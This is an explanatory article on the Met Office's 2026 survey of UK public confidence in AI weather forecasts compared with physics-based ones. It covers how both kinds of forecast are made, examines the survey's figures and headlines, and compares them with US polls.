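# The Met Office survey on public confidence in AI weather forecasts

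## What is an AI weather forecast?

An AI weather forecast takes its central prediction from a computer model trained on past weather data. The forecasts that television, radio and phone apps have carried for decades come from models that solve equations for the motion and heat of the atmosphere. Meteorologists call the older method numerical weather prediction (NWP) and the newer one machine learning weather prediction (MLWP). The plainer names are physics-based forecast and AI forecast.

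*UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods*, a Met Office announcement from August 2026, gives the results of a survey of more than 6,000 UK adults. About 80% said they would be confident making decisions with physics-based forecasts, and about 40% said the same of possible AI forecasts. In its commentary on the results, *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*, the Met Office notes that AI models are not yet a routine part of its forecast, so most respondents were rating something they had little experience of.

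The Met Office is the UK's national weather service. The government's *Met Office* entry lists it as an executive agency sponsored by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That department funds the Met Office's *Public Weather Service*, which provides forecasts to everyone in the country and issues yellow, amber and red warnings through the National Severe Weather Warning Service.

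### From measurements to a starting state

On Monday evening, a phone in Leeds might show a forecast of 14 °C and a 60% chance of rain for Thursday afternoon. Such a forecast begins with measurements from satellites, weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys. The Met Office collects about 385 million of these a day and discards most of them, according to *Data assimilation for numerical weather prediction* by Thomas (2025), one of its scientists. It does this because neighbouring satellite readings tend to share the same errors, several may fall inside one cell of the model's grid, and there is no time to process them all. Software also rejects readings that are physically implausible or too far from what the previous forecast implied. *From space to forecast* (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF),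 an intergovernmental centre whose output many national services use, receives around 800 million observations a day and makes only around 60 million available to its forecasting system.

What survives still leaves large gaps, over oceans and high in the atmosphere especially, and a model needs a value for every variable at every point of its grid. Data assimilation fills the gaps. As the Met Office explains it, the process begins with the "background", which is the previous forecast's picture of the present moment, and corrects that picture with the new observations. How far the correction goes depends on how uncertain each of the two is. In the simplest textbook case, with one quantity at one place, the rule is:

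analysis = background + w × (observation − background), where w = b² / (b² + o²)

Here b is the typical error of the background and o is the typical error of the observation. Suppose the last forecast for Leeds was 10 °C, with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer there reads 12 °C, with a typical error of 1 degree. Then w is 4/5 and the best estimate is 11.6 °C. The real calculation handles millions of values together and uses observations of one variable to adjust others. For example, a low pressure reading also changes the estimated winds nearby. The result, called the analysis, is the starting state for the next forecast. The Met Office repeats the process every six hours for its global model and every hour for its more detailed UK model.

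### Stepping the equations forward

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid. In June 2025 the Met Office's global model had points about 10 km apart on 70 levels, about 350 million points in all. At each point the model stores values for wind, temperature, pressure and other variables. Its equations (Newton's laws for a fluid on a rotating planet, with conservation of mass and heat) give the rate at which each value is changing. The computer uses those rates to calculate the state of the atmosphere a few minutes later, then repeats the calculation from the new state. Melvin (2017), in *Atmospheric Modelling*, gave the Met Office's step at the time as four minutes, so a seven-day forecast took 2,520 steps.

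The time steps have to be short because air, and the waves moving through it, can cross a grid cell quickly. Melvin calculated that with the simplest stepping method, sound waves alone would limit a 10 km model to steps of under 30 seconds. The Met Office's method does more computation at each step so that the steps can be longer. The equations can't represent anything smaller than a grid cell, such as an individual shower cloud or the turbulence near the ground, so the model uses approximate formulas instead. A finer model, with points 1.5 km apart over the UK, represents more of this detail and takes the weather at its edges from the global model.

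All this takes a supercomputer. According to Thomas's figures, one seven-day global run used 414 nodes, each in effect a powerful computer, for 58 minutes.

### Learning the steps from past weather

An AI model also turns the state of the atmosphere at one time into the state some hours later, but it uses a neural network instead of solving the equations. A neural network is a very large formula with millions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers and requires many examples of one state followed by the next.

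The examples come mostly from reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather made by running a single modern data assimilation system over decades of old observations. This produces a complete and consistent map of the atmosphere for every hour, even for places where nobody was measuring. Most AI models use ERA5, which ECMWF produces for the European Union and which reaches back to 1940 with grid points 31 km apart. ECMWF is producing a successor, ERA6, with a 14 km grid and expects the first part in late 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026).

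During training, the network receives the reanalysis for a particular time, for example six in the morning on a day in 1987, and produces a map for noon. Software compares that map with the reanalysis for noon and adjusts the numbers in the network to reduce the error. It repeats this for other days, going through decades of weather many times. The developers keep some years back for testing. For AIFS-SUBS, an experimental model that forecasts up to six weeks ahead, ECMWF trained on ERA5 from 1979 to 2015, then refined the model on more recent data, but left out 2007 to 2011 entirely. Snell (2026) explains in *AIFS-SUBS* that the events that matter most at that range occur only a few times a year, so one test year would not have been enough.

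To make a forecast, the trained network takes today's analysis and predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. That prediction becomes the next input, and 28 rounds produce a seven-day forecast. In *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025) at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology point out that errors can build up from round to round. AIFS-SUBS takes steps of a whole day partly for this reason. Trotta and colleagues also note that AI maps tend to look smoother than physics-based ones. Training rewards predictions in the middle of the plausible range, which lose small, sharp features.

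The model needs very little computing to run because it takes 28 large steps instead of 2,520 small ones, usually on a coarser grid, and uses arithmetic that suits modern AI chips. The Royal Statistical Society's *CCTF publish new explainer* (2025) reports that a global AI forecast takes minutes, compared with several hours for a traditional high-resolution cycle. It also cites estimates that ECMWF's main AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), uses about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. Training requires a lot of computing, but developers do it only once for each version of the model.

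That thousandfold saving applies to the prediction step. Most AI models still start from an analysis produced by a data assimilation system, which includes a physics-based forecast. Thomas estimates that assimilation takes about as much computing as one day of the forecast model's run. By that estimate, assimilation accounts for about an eighth of the computing for a seven-day forecast, and that eighth would remain even if the prediction step took no computing at all. A physics-based model also helped to produce the reanalysis used as training data. One reason the Met Office's *AI in weather science* gives for keeping the supercomputer is that it will produce some of the data from which AI models learn.

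One exception is ECMWF's prototype AI-DOP (Direct Observation Prediction), which is trained on observations alone, without reanalysis, and does not start from an analysis. It builds its own starting state by stepping through the latest 30 hours of observations in six-hour blocks, then continues forward in time to produce the forecast. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes two versions that run every day, with grids of about 100 km and 30 km, and can produce a forecast within minutes of the latest data arriving. They use only a limited selection of the available observations.

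### Why forecasters run a model many times

The analysis is never exactly right, and in a chaotic atmosphere small errors at the start can grow into large ones within days. To account for this, forecasters run an ensemble of many forecasts for the same period, each from a slightly different starting state. If 30 runs out of 50 bring rain to Leeds on Thursday afternoon, the raw chance of rain is 60%. The Met Office explains that confidence in the forecast is high when the runs agree. If they differ widely, its meteorologists may describe more than one possible outcome.

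AI models' low computing needs help most with ensembles, because slightly varied versions of one analysis can start fifty predictions, and the prediction step then takes most of the computing. ECMWF already runs an AI ensemble, AIFS-ENS, as part of its regular service. The Royal Statistical Society reports that many scientists are cautious about whether the spread of the ensemble's predictions covers the real uncertainty.

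### From model output to the phone

Raw model output needs statistical correction, or post-processing, before it can serve as a forecast for Leeds. A grid cell has one average height, while the city has hills and valleys, and any model has systematic errors, such as running a little cold on clear nights. Trotta and colleagues describe the steps in IMPROVER, software that follows the Met Office's post-processing strategy and that the Australian bureau also uses. It adjusts temperature for differences in height. For each place and each number of hours ahead, it calculates the model's average error over the previous 30 days and removes it. It also checks the probabilities against what happened. If rain followed only half of the recent forecasts that gave a 60% chance, the software lowers the next 60% forecast. In August 2024, the Met Office replaced the system behind its app and website with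 one that combines its high-resolution models with ensembles to fill in the seven-day tables.

Met Office meteorologists then compare their own models with those of ECMWF and of the American and German services, and check them against the latest observations. For instance, a forecaster who sees unexpected cloud during the day can change the forecast, because the cloud can keep temperatures down and lead to fog overnight. Forecasters also use long-established rules of thumb for close calls, such as whether rain will turn to snow. The finished forecast then goes out as a symbol on a phone, a broadcast, a briefing to emergency services or a severe weather warning.

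### Four meanings of the phrase

Machine learning can enter this chain at several points, and people use "AI forecast" for at least four different arrangements.

The oldest kind is **machine learning used for correction**. *Developing trustworthy AI for weather and climate* (McGovern, Tissot and Bostrom, 2024) traces simple statistical methods of this kind back several decades in the environmental sciences. It also gives a newer example, a system that combines a physics-based storm model with lightning data to improve hail predictions for the next hour. The Met Office has used machine learning in forecasting for some years, according to TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast*. The equations still make the central prediction, so the result counts as a physics-based forecast. People who say they would not rely on AI may have been relying on this kind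 for a long time.

Strictly speaking, an AI weather forecast is one in which an AI model makes the central prediction. One such model is AIFS, which ECMWF has supported as an operational system since February 2025. The other steps in producing the forecast can stay much the same. When Trotta and colleagues used IMPROVER to correct AIFS output, they changed none of IMPROVER's settings, and the correction helped about as much as it does with output from physics-based models.

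A **blended forecast** combines the output of physics-based and machine-learning models. The Australian team gave each model a weight that varied with the number of hours ahead, and found that adding AIFS to two physics-based forecasts improved the blend even where AIFS was not the best of the three. This can happen because the models make partly different mistakes, which offset one another when averaged. One of the Met Office's stated aims is an "optimal blend" of the two kinds of model, which would mean that people in Britain see blended forecasts on their phones.

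Finally, a **chatbot that describes the weather** uses a language model, the kind of AI that produces text, to turn a table of forecast numbers into sentences. It doesn't predict anything itself. According to Bell's *The Met Office just taught AI to watch weather data*, the Met Office produces nearly 300 text-based products, all drafted by meteorologists, and has been testing whether AI could do some of the writing. Such a system can misreport a good forecast or describe a bad one fluently. The accuracy of the forecast itself depends on the model that supplied the numbers.

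## What did the survey find, and does it show that most people distrust AI forecasts?

For each type of forecast, the Met Office's researchers asked how confident people would be in using it to make everyday and high-stakes decisions, and how accurate they thought it was for daily and severe weather. Edward Pope, a Science Fellow at the Met Office, led the study with support from the Public Weather Service. It appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence for the Earth Systems*. The table gives the Met Office's results and a second set of confidence figures from the technology news site TechRadar.

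| Measure | Physics-based forecasts | AI forecasts | Difference | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident using them, for everyday and important decisions | about 80% | about 40% | 40 points | Met Office |
| Rated accurate, for daily and severe weather | about 78% | about 45% | 33 points | Met Office |
| Did not know how accurate | under 1% | about 20% | 19 to 20 points | Met Office |
| Confident (question and base not given) | 87.7% | 49.4% | 38.3 points | TechRadar |
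| "Very confident" (question and base not given) | 30% | 11% | 19 points | TechRadar |

The Met Office gives the same rounded confidence figures for both kinds of decision. This is a little surprising, because people might want more from a forecast before moving a wedding than before leaving an umbrella at home. Rounding may hide a small difference. Many respondents may also have had a general feeling about each type of forecast and given the same answer to both questions.

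Perceived accuracy and confidence are related, but they can differ. In an earlier paper, *Quantifying how user-interaction can modify the perception of the value of climate information*, Pope and colleagues used decision theory to analyse how the value people see in a forecast depends on how accurate they believe it is. For example, if moving a village fête indoors costs £1,000 and a storm would cost the organiser £4,000 if the fête were outdoors, moving makes sense when the chance of a storm is above 25%. An organiser who thinks storm warnings come true half the time will therefore act on a warning, while one who thinks they come true one time in ten will ignore it. The decision also depends on the size of the possible loss, so an organiser with only £1,500 to lose should stay outdoors even when the chance of a storm is 50%.

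In the survey, 45% of people expected AI forecasts to be accurate, and 40% were confident in using them. This means at least about one respondent in twenty expected the forecasts to be accurate but did not say they were confident in using them.

The Met Office's announcement and commentary leave out most of the survey's method. They omit the survey dates, the exact questions, the answer scales and the descriptions of each forecast type that respondents saw. They also don't include how the researchers recruited people, whether they weighted the answers to match the population, or any results by age or other group. Press coverage doesn't provide these details either, and several of them affect what the percentages mean.

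### Two sets of confidence figures

TechRadar's article gives the journal's name as the study's title, and it does not identify the question behind its figures of 87.7% and 49.4% or whose answers they cover. The decimal places suggest that the figures came from the paper itself, since the Met Office's own accounts contain only rounded ones.

One possible explanation is that TechRadar's figures leave out people who answered "don't know". This fits the figure for AI forecasts well. If 40% of all respondents were confident and 19% didn't know, then 40 out of the remaining 81 were confident, which is 49.4%. But it doesn't fit the figure for physics-based forecasts well, because confidence would rise from 80% to 87.7% only if about 9% of people had answered "don't know", and under 1% did so when asked about accuracy. The share could have been higher for confidence, but it's hard to see why it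 would be nine times higher.

The figures might instead apply to only one kind of decision, such as everyday ones, but the Met Office puts confidence in physics-based forecasts at around 80% for both kinds, well below 87.7%. Alternatively, the two sets of figures may be based on different definitions of "confident". If the scale had an option such as "slightly confident", counting it as confident would raise both percentages. Nothing that the Met Office or TechRadar published shows which explanation is right, so there is no basis for rejecting either set.

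The choice between the two sets of figures hardly affects the comparison between forecast types, since the gap is 40 points in one set and 38 in the other. But it does affect any claim about "most people", because 40% is clearly a minority, while 49.4% is so close to half that sampling error alone could put the true figure on either side.

### Testing the headline

TechRadar's headline was "Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast". The trade magazine Meteorological Technology International used the headline "UK public trusts AI weather forecasts less than traditional methods". Every set of confidence and accuracy figures supports the magazine's comparison, but TechRadar's claim about what a majority thinks is harder to establish.

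The Met Office's 40% are the people who said they would be confident using an AI forecast. Among the rest, some may expect AI forecasts to be wrong too often. Others may think the forecasts could well be good but want to see them work before relying on them, or may have no opinion. Only the first group distrusts AI forecasts in the ordinary sense of the word.

The accuracy question best shows how many respondents could distrust AI forecasts. About 45% thought the forecasts would be accurate and about 20% did not know, which leaves at most about 35% who gave any other answer. Even if all of them had answered "inaccurate", they would be a minority, and a smaller group than those who expected accuracy. If the scale had a midpoint, some of them will have chosen that instead. Rounding doesn't change the conclusion, because with 45% answering "accurate", the "don't know" share would have to be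 below 5% for the remaining answers to make up a majority.

Some of those 35 may also doubt weather forecasts in general, since about 21 respondents in 100 gave an answer other than "accurate" or "don't know" for physics-based forecasts. The Met Office's description suggests that the same people rated both types. If so, between 14 and 35 in 100 rated AI forecasts worse than "accurate" without doing the same for physics-based ones. The figure is 14 if everyone who doubted physics-based forecasts also doubted AI forecasts.

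About three-fifths of the 33-point gap in perceived accuracy between physics-based and AI forecasts corresponds to more people saying they don't know. The "don't know" share is 19 or 20 points higher for AI forecasts, and the share giving some other answer is 13 or 14 points higher. Among respondents who gave an opinion, 56% (45 out of 80) expected AI forecasts to be accurate, compared with about 79% for physics-based forecasts. If the whole public were pressed for an opinion, the share could differ from 56%, because people who say they don't know may lean differently from the others.

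Many people answer "don't know" when surveyed about AI. King's College London surveyed 2,000 people in the UK aged 16 and over in April 2026, and reports that around a quarter to a third chose "don't know" on each of a series of statements about AI. The Met Office survey's "don't know" share of a fifth for AI forecasts is therefore unremarkable. Its share of under 1% for physics-based forecasts is more unusual.

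The Met Office published the "don't know" figures in its commentary but not in its announcement. Both press articles took their quotations from the announcement, and neither includes the figures.

TechRadar's headline has more support on confidence, but the Met Office's accounts don't show that most people lack confidence in AI forecasts. About 40% of people said they would be confident using them, so about 60% did not. The accounts don't give a "don't know" figure for this question or show whether respondents had that option. If the same fifth chose it, about 40% gave some other answer, which is no more than the share who were confident. A majority could have said they would lack confidence only if "don't know" and any neutral answers totalled less than 10%. About 20% of respondents did not say they would be confident in physics-based forecasts either, so up to a third of the 60% could be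 people who are wary of every forecast.

The Met Office has good reason to take the 60% seriously, because a person who ignores a flood warning is in danger whether they distrust it or just aren't sure about it. But that danger doesn't show that the 60% have considered AI forecasts and rejected them, which is how most readers would understand the headline.

TechRadar's article opens with a milder claim than its headline, saying that the majority "don't fully trust" the idea of AI forecasts. This is true if fully trusting a forecast means being "very confident" in it, since only 11% were very confident in AI forecasts. But only 30% were very confident in physics-based forecasts, so by the same standard most people don't fully trust the forecasts they already use.

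The word "still" is also a problem because it implies an earlier measurement, and the Met Office believes its study is the first of its kind. "Won't" is a prediction about behaviour, but the survey recorded only what people expected to do. People's attitudes to AI can also differ considerably from their expected use of it. In the survey by King's College London, 48% said they would rather avoid AI-based technologies, but only 26% disagreed that they would use AI in the future. So at least 22% of respondents wanted to avoid AI but did not disagree that they would use it.

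A headline consistent with the Met Office's figures might read, "Two in five would be confident using an AI weather forecast, and one in five don't know how accurate it would be."

### Wording and answer scales

Without the exact questions, it's hard to tell how much of the gap comes from their wording. Other UK surveys suggest that wording can make a large difference.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants read an article and rated their confidence in the accuracy of its information. Some saw a one-sentence disclaimer at the bottom that attributed the article to "ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The disclaimer lowered perceived accuracy. Because the participants who saw it were chosen at random, differences between the readers can't easily explain the result.

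The percentage of people reported as confident depends on which answers researchers count as confident. Participants in that experiment chose from "no confidence", "little confidence", "some confidence", "confidence" and "high confidence". Someone with "some confidence" could reasonably be counted as confident or not, and including that answer raises the percentage. The Met Office's 80% and 40% must depend on a similar choice if its scale had several levels, as TechRadar's "very confident" figures suggest it did.

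The experiment offered no "don't know" option either, so people without an opinion had to pick one of the five answers. If the Met Office had done the same, the fifth of its respondents who said "don't know" would have had to choose other answers, and the share rating AI forecasts as accurate could have been anywhere between 45% and 65% without any change in what people believed. Offering "don't know" makes the survey more informative, but it lowers the share rating AI forecasts as accurate much more than the share for physics-based forecasts.

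Respondents may also have answered differently depending on who they imagined was making the AI forecast, and what for. The 2025/2026 public engagement survey by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) found that both the user and the purpose affected how comfortable adults were with data use. 75% were comfortable with the public sector using data to uncover patterns and trends, but only 54% were comfortable with businesses doing so. For making better decisions and delivering services, the figures were 79% and 77%. Respondents who pictured an AI forecast from an unfamiliar app with no forecasters had more reason to be doubtful than those who pictured one from the Met Office, with its meteorologists checking the output.

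Part of the gap may be a reaction to AI in general. *Public skepticism about the use of AI in scientific research* reports a nationally representative UK survey of 1,465 people. In the survey, 77% supported public funding for scientific research, but support fell to 42% when the research involved generative AI, which produces text and images. This 35-point drop is about as large as the gap in perceived accuracy in the Met Office survey. The similar size could be a coincidence, since funding research differs from relying on a forecast, but it does show that a gap this large can appear on a subject unrelated to the weather.

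The order of the questions could also have affected the answers. If respondents rated physics-based forecasts first, they had a familiar standard in mind when they rated the AI ones. Being asked about both may also have encouraged them to look for a difference. Researchers can check for these effects by reversing the order for half the sample, or by asking each half about only one type of forecast. The Met Office doesn't mention either check in its accounts of the survey.

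### Who answered

The number of respondents is the survey's clearest strength. If the researchers had picked 6,000 adults purely at random, the usual 95% margin of error for a percentage near 50% would be:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 6,000) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points

Weighting usually widens the margin of error, because some people's answers count for more than others'. If it reduced the effective sample to 3,000, the margin would be 1.8 points. Either way, a gap of 40 points, or even 13, is too large to be due to chance.

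The formula assumes that every adult had the same chance of taking part, which real surveys can only approximate. Verian, a polling company, does this by restricting its Public Voice panel to people living at a controlled sample of addresses from Royal Mail's master database, so nobody can simply sign up (*Polling Methodological Note*, 2026). Verian describes this as relatively expensive. Many online polls use cheaper panels of volunteers, who may differ from other adults in ways that affect their answers.

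Surveying more people does not correct such a difference. Suppose that half of all adults use AI tools, and that 50% of users and 30% of non-users would be confident in an AI forecast. The true figure for all adults is then 40%. A panel in which 70% of members use AI tools would give a figure of 44%, whether 600 people answered or 60,000. That 4-point error is three times the margin of error for 6,000 people. Weighting by age, sex and region would remove it only if those characteristics accounted for who used AI. The error in this example overstates confidence in AI forecasts, but a panel with too few AI users would understate it.

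Only a much larger error would close the gap between the two types of forecast. The respondents seem to have rated both types, so a tendency to be generous or harsh about forecasts in general would push both figures in the same direction. An unrepresentative sample is more of a problem for claims about the level of confidence, such as whether 40% or 50% of the public is confident in AI forecasts.

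The date of the interviews also matters. Verian's note, for instance, gives interview dates of 12 to 15 December 2025. The Met Office published its results in August 2026, but research can take a year or more to get from interviews to a journal. If people were interviewed before February 2025, when ECMWF's AI model became operational, they had even less reason to have heard of AI forecasts, and the share answering "don't know" could have changed since.

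An average for all adults can also hide large differences between groups. In the survey on research funding, support fell especially sharply among scientifically literate people, which would be surprising if the doubts came from knowing little about science. The 40% should be read differently if the same is true of weather forecasts, but the Met Office's public accounts of the survey give no breakdown that could show whether it is.

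### A familiar forecast and a hypothetical one

Respondents compared physics-based forecasts, which they use every day, with AI forecasts, which most of them had never knowingly used. The Met Office describes the AI forecasts in the survey as ones "that could be generated with AI in the future". People could rate physics-based forecasts from years of checking an app and then seeing whether it rained. Their ratings probably reflected the whole service, including the Met Office's name, the presenters and the meteorologists who adjust the output. They had only a description and their existing views of AI to help them rate AI forecasts. Pope calls the resulting doubts "rational scepticism".

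The 40-point gap therefore combines the effect of AI with the effect of novelty. One way to separate them would be to ask some respondents about a physics-based model that the Met Office had not yet introduced. If only 55% were confident in that model, 25 of the 40 points would be due to novelty and 15 to AI. Another way would be to show two random groups the same forecast and accuracy record, but tell only one group that an AI model had produced the forecast. The Met Office's accounts include neither comparison.

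The survey is still useful as a measure of first reactions. If the Met Office announced tomorrow that it had switched to an AI model, people would respond with the beliefs they have now. The survey doesn't measure how they would rate AI forecasts after a year of using them, but the Met Office hopes to track this by repeating the survey.

It is also unclear what people understood by "physics-based". People can check the forecast every morning without knowing how the Met Office produces it, so some of the 80% who would be confident in physics-based forecasts may have been thinking of the weather forecast they already use.

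The choice between two types of forecast leaves out much of what lies between them. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026), by Shipway, Bain and colleagues, all at the Met Office, distinguishes five ways of making a forecast.

- **Independent physics-based:** the equations produce the forecast. Most operational weather forecasts are currently of this kind.
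- **Hybrid-integrated:** a neural network runs inside the physics-based model, for example in place of an approximate formula for small-scale processes. Each affects the other as the forecast proceeds.
- **Hybrid-composite:** information passes in one direction only. For instance, an AI model predicts the large-scale weather pattern, and the physics-based model is then steered towards it.
- **Augmented:** machine learning comes in after the main model has run. This includes adding AI predictions to a physics-based ensemble, or combining the output of several models.
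- **Independent machine learning:** an AI model makes the prediction without a physics-based model running alongside it.

Shipway and colleagues use "blended" for this whole range. A blended forecast in the usual, narrower sense belongs in their augmented category.

People who were asked about an "AI forecast" most likely imagined the last of the five, but the Met Office is aiming for a blend. Shipway and colleagues suggest that the best weather forecasts may come from combining AI models' accuracy on large-scale patterns with the fine detail of physics-based models.

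The Met Office reports no ratings for a blended forecast, and its accounts don't show whether the researchers asked about one. Confidence in a blend wouldn't necessarily fall halfway between 40% and 80%. People who see AI as a useful second opinion might be more confident in a blend than in a physics-based forecast, while people who think any use of AI spoils a forecast might rate the blend as low as AI on its own.

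## Do other surveys find the same?

The Met Office believes its survey was the first of its kind. The closest comparisons are two American polls from 2025, which partly agree with it. Americans, like people in the UK, think well of the forecasts they already use, and about one in five have no view on whether people or algorithms forecast better. But most Americans want AI to play some part in weather forecasting.

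Neither YouGov nor Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, asked what the Met Office asked. YouGov's *Weather Forecasts* (2025) reports a poll of 1,100 US adult citizens conducted from 10 to 12 December. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults from 9 to 15 June and asked half of them its question about weather.

| Survey | What people judged | Answers on offer | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
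| Met Office (UK) | Their confidence in physics-based forecasts and possible AI forecasts, and the accuracy of each | Not given in the Met Office's accounts | About 20% on the accuracy of AI forecasts |
| YouGov (US) | Whether human meteorologists or algorithms are more reliable | Human meteorologists, algorithms, both equally accurate, not sure | 22% |
| Pew Research Center (US) | How much of a role AI should play in forecasting the weather | Big role, small role, no role at all, not sure | 14% |

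The surveys asked about different attitudes, so the gaps between their percentages can't be treated as differences between countries. Someone who wants AI to play a role in forecasting may still lack confidence in a forecast that comes from an AI model alone, and someone who trusts a meteorologist over an algorithm may not mind which kind of model the meteorologist uses.

### Meteorologists or algorithms

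YouGov first asked people how accurate they found the forecasts from each source they used. Among users of weather apps, 33% said "very accurate" and 58% "somewhat accurate". For television, the figures were 34% and 59%. Even for social media, the lowest-rated source, they were 18% and 67%.

These totals of 85% or more are higher than the 78% of UK adults who rated physics-based forecasts accurate, but the American question makes a high total easier to reach. Only people who used a source rated it, and people who think an app is useless have probably stopped using it. People with a lukewarm opinion could also choose "somewhat accurate".

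YouGov then asked which was "more reliable when it comes to accurately forecasting the weather". It had asked 1,000 US adult citizens the same question in April 2023 (YouGov, *Weather Forecasts*, 2023).

| Answer | April 2023 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human meteorologists | 25% | 28% |
| Algorithms | 10% | 5% |
| Both are equally accurate | 37% | 45% |
| Not sure | 28% | 22% |

In 2025, more than five times as many people preferred meteorologists as preferred algorithms. But half of all respondents thought algorithms were at least as good, and only 28% thought they were worse.

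The fall from 10% to 5% for algorithms is probably real, because the margin of error on that change is about 2.7 points after allowing for YouGov's weighting. The three-point rise for meteorologists is well within its margin of about 4.6 points. The fall doesn't seem to be a turn against computers, since the share who rated algorithms at least as good as people went from 47% to 50%, which is no clear change. Fewer people now think algorithms are better, more think the two are level, and fewer are unsure. YouGov drew both samples from volunteers on its panel, so a change in who joins the panel could also account for some of these shifts.

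The word "algorithms" is a bigger difficulty, because physics-based models are algorithms too, and American meteorologists rely on them every day. The question therefore compares people with computers, while the Met Office's compares two kinds of computer model. Some of the 45% may have chosen "both" because they know that forecasters and models work together.

In YouGov's poll, only 1% to 3% of people were unsure how accurate their own sources were, but 22% were unsure about meteorologists and algorithms. The Met Office found almost the same contrast in how many people were unsure about physics-based and AI forecasts. YouGov didn't mention AI, so much of the uncertainty in the Met Office survey may come from asking about forecasting methods, which most people have never had a reason to think about.

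### Who issues the forecast

In the same YouGov poll, 69% of Americans rated the National Weather Service (NWS), the US government's forecasting agency, as trustworthy or very trustworthy, and 3% called it untrustworthy. The poll doesn't show how much of that trust would remain if the agency switched to AI models.

*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* offers partial evidence from two online experiments with 599 residents of China. Participants trusted warnings from the government more than warnings from AI. When both sources gave the same warning, people trusted it even more and intended more strongly to protect themselves. When the two conflicted, people tended to follow the more severe warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it.

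The experiment compared government warnings, which had an official body behind them, with AI warnings, which did not. The lower trust in AI warnings looks similar to the Met Office's result, but it could reflect the lack of an official body as well as distrust of the technology. If the Met Office used an AI model to help decide on a red warning, the warning would still come from the Met Office. The finding about matching warnings is closer to that situation and is more encouraging.

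*Humanizing the Forecast* (Olaiya, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2025) examined AI that writes about the weather rather than predicting it. It found that people generally saw AI-generated weather articles as trustworthy and useful, but remained sceptical about their accuracy and emotional depth.

### What American forecasters thought in 2021 to 2023

Professional forecasters encountered these tools before the public did. Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024) interviewed 29 forecasters between October 2021 and July 2023 for *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters’ Perceptions of AI/ML*. The last interview took place 19 months before ECMWF's AI model became operational, so the results reflect early opinion.

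Sixteen of the forecasters looked at experimental AI products for severe storms, and the other thirteen, interviewed later, looked at one for coastal fog. None opposed using AI in forecasting. They hoped for more accurate guidance, faster and more frequent model runs, finer detail, and help spotting patterns in more data than a person can read. Several expected to spend less time studying model output and more time explaining the forecast to emergency managers and the public.

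Their main technical fear was about extreme weather. An AI model learns from past cases, and its training record may include only one example of a given kind of disaster in a county. One forecaster pointed out that the laws of physics don't constrain such a model when conditions fall outside its training data, and would trust a physics-based model more for extremes. Others worried that they would not be able to tell why a model had made a prediction, or that its forecasts would change sharply from one run to the next. Many also said that they or their colleagues feared losing their jobs.

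Some of the hopes rested on a mistaken belief, held by several forecasters, that an AI model goes on learning from each forecast it makes. Developers usually train a model, put it to use and retrain it only occasionally. Since even some professionals were unclear about this in 2023, the British public's uncertainty about AI forecasts is hardly surprising.

Wirz and colleagues also tested the effect of the AI label. They randomly assigned 12 of the 29 participants to interviews that described the product only as "new guidance", and told them at the end that some developers and meteorologists considered it AI. None of the 12 said this lowered their opinion of it. Several didn't care as long as the product performed well, and some thought better of it. One forecaster who had been neutral to slightly negative about machine learning became more positive after seeing how much the product resembled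 familiar guidance.

This is very different from the 40-point gap among the British public, perhaps partly because the forecasters examined the product before they heard the label, whereas the Met Office's respondents had little besides the label to go on. But there were only twelve forecasters, and they were experts answering researchers who work on AI. Wirz and colleagues warn that forecasters may have been reluctant to voice opposition, and that those who disliked the idea may have declined to take part.

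When asked which term meant more to their work, most of the forecasters chose "machine learning" and only one chose "artificial intelligence". Some just knew "machine learning" from conferences, but others associated AI with bad publicity. "You never see in the movies AI going right," one said. A public survey about "machine learning" might therefore get more favourable answers than one about AI, or more "don't knows" from people who have never heard the term.

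Opinions shifted over the two years. In the early interviews, forecasters mostly looked forward to seeing what AI could do. Forecasters interviewed later had more direct experience, mentioned particular models such as GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, and supported AI with more reservations. The number of strong enthusiasts stayed about the same. The later group consisted of different people, who worked on a different hazard, so some of the shift may just reflect who they were. Still, experience seems to have given these forecasters more specific criticisms, which is a reason to doubt that familiarity always makes people less critical.

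### Weather among other uses of AI

Pew asked Americans how much of a role AI should play in ten areas. It split its sample in two and gave each half questions on five of the areas, in random order.

| Area | Big role | Small role | No role | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 35% | 39% | 12% | 14% |
| Searching for financial crimes | 35% | 35% | 13% | 16% |
| Searching for fraud in benefits claims | 32% | 38% | 15% | 14% |
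| Developing new medicines | 31% | 35% | 18% | 16% |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 23% | 38% | 22% | 17% |
| Providing mental health support | 11% | 34% | 36% | 18% |
| Selecting jurors | 5% | 28% | 47% | 19% |
| Deciding how to govern the country | 4% | 23% | 60% | 13% |
| Judging whether two people could fall in love | 3% | 16% | 66% | 15% |
| Advising people about their faith in God | 3% | 8% | 73% | 16% |

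Weather forecasting comes first, with 74% in favour of AI playing at least a small role, but it is only four points ahead of the two kinds of fraud and crime detection. Pew Research Center notes in its summary that Americans are fairly receptive to AI in heavy analytical work. Weather forecasting clearly fits that description because it involves a great deal of data, and its results can be checked against the next day's weather.

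The same respondents were not keen on AI in general. Half said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, while 10% were more excited than concerned. More than half (54%) thought they would never trust AI to make important decisions for them. Yet only 12% wanted to keep it out of weather forecasting altogether. People's general feelings about AI are evidently a poor guide to what they think of its use in forecasting.

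How far the 74% conflicts with the Met Office's 40% depends on what people meant by a "small role", the most popular answer. Machine learning that corrects a model's usual errors would count as a small role, and so might one AI model in a blended forecast. Neither would require confidence in an AI model's prediction on its own. The 35% who wanted a big role are more like the people the Met Office was trying to count. That figure is close to 40%, but the questions were so different that this could easily be chance.

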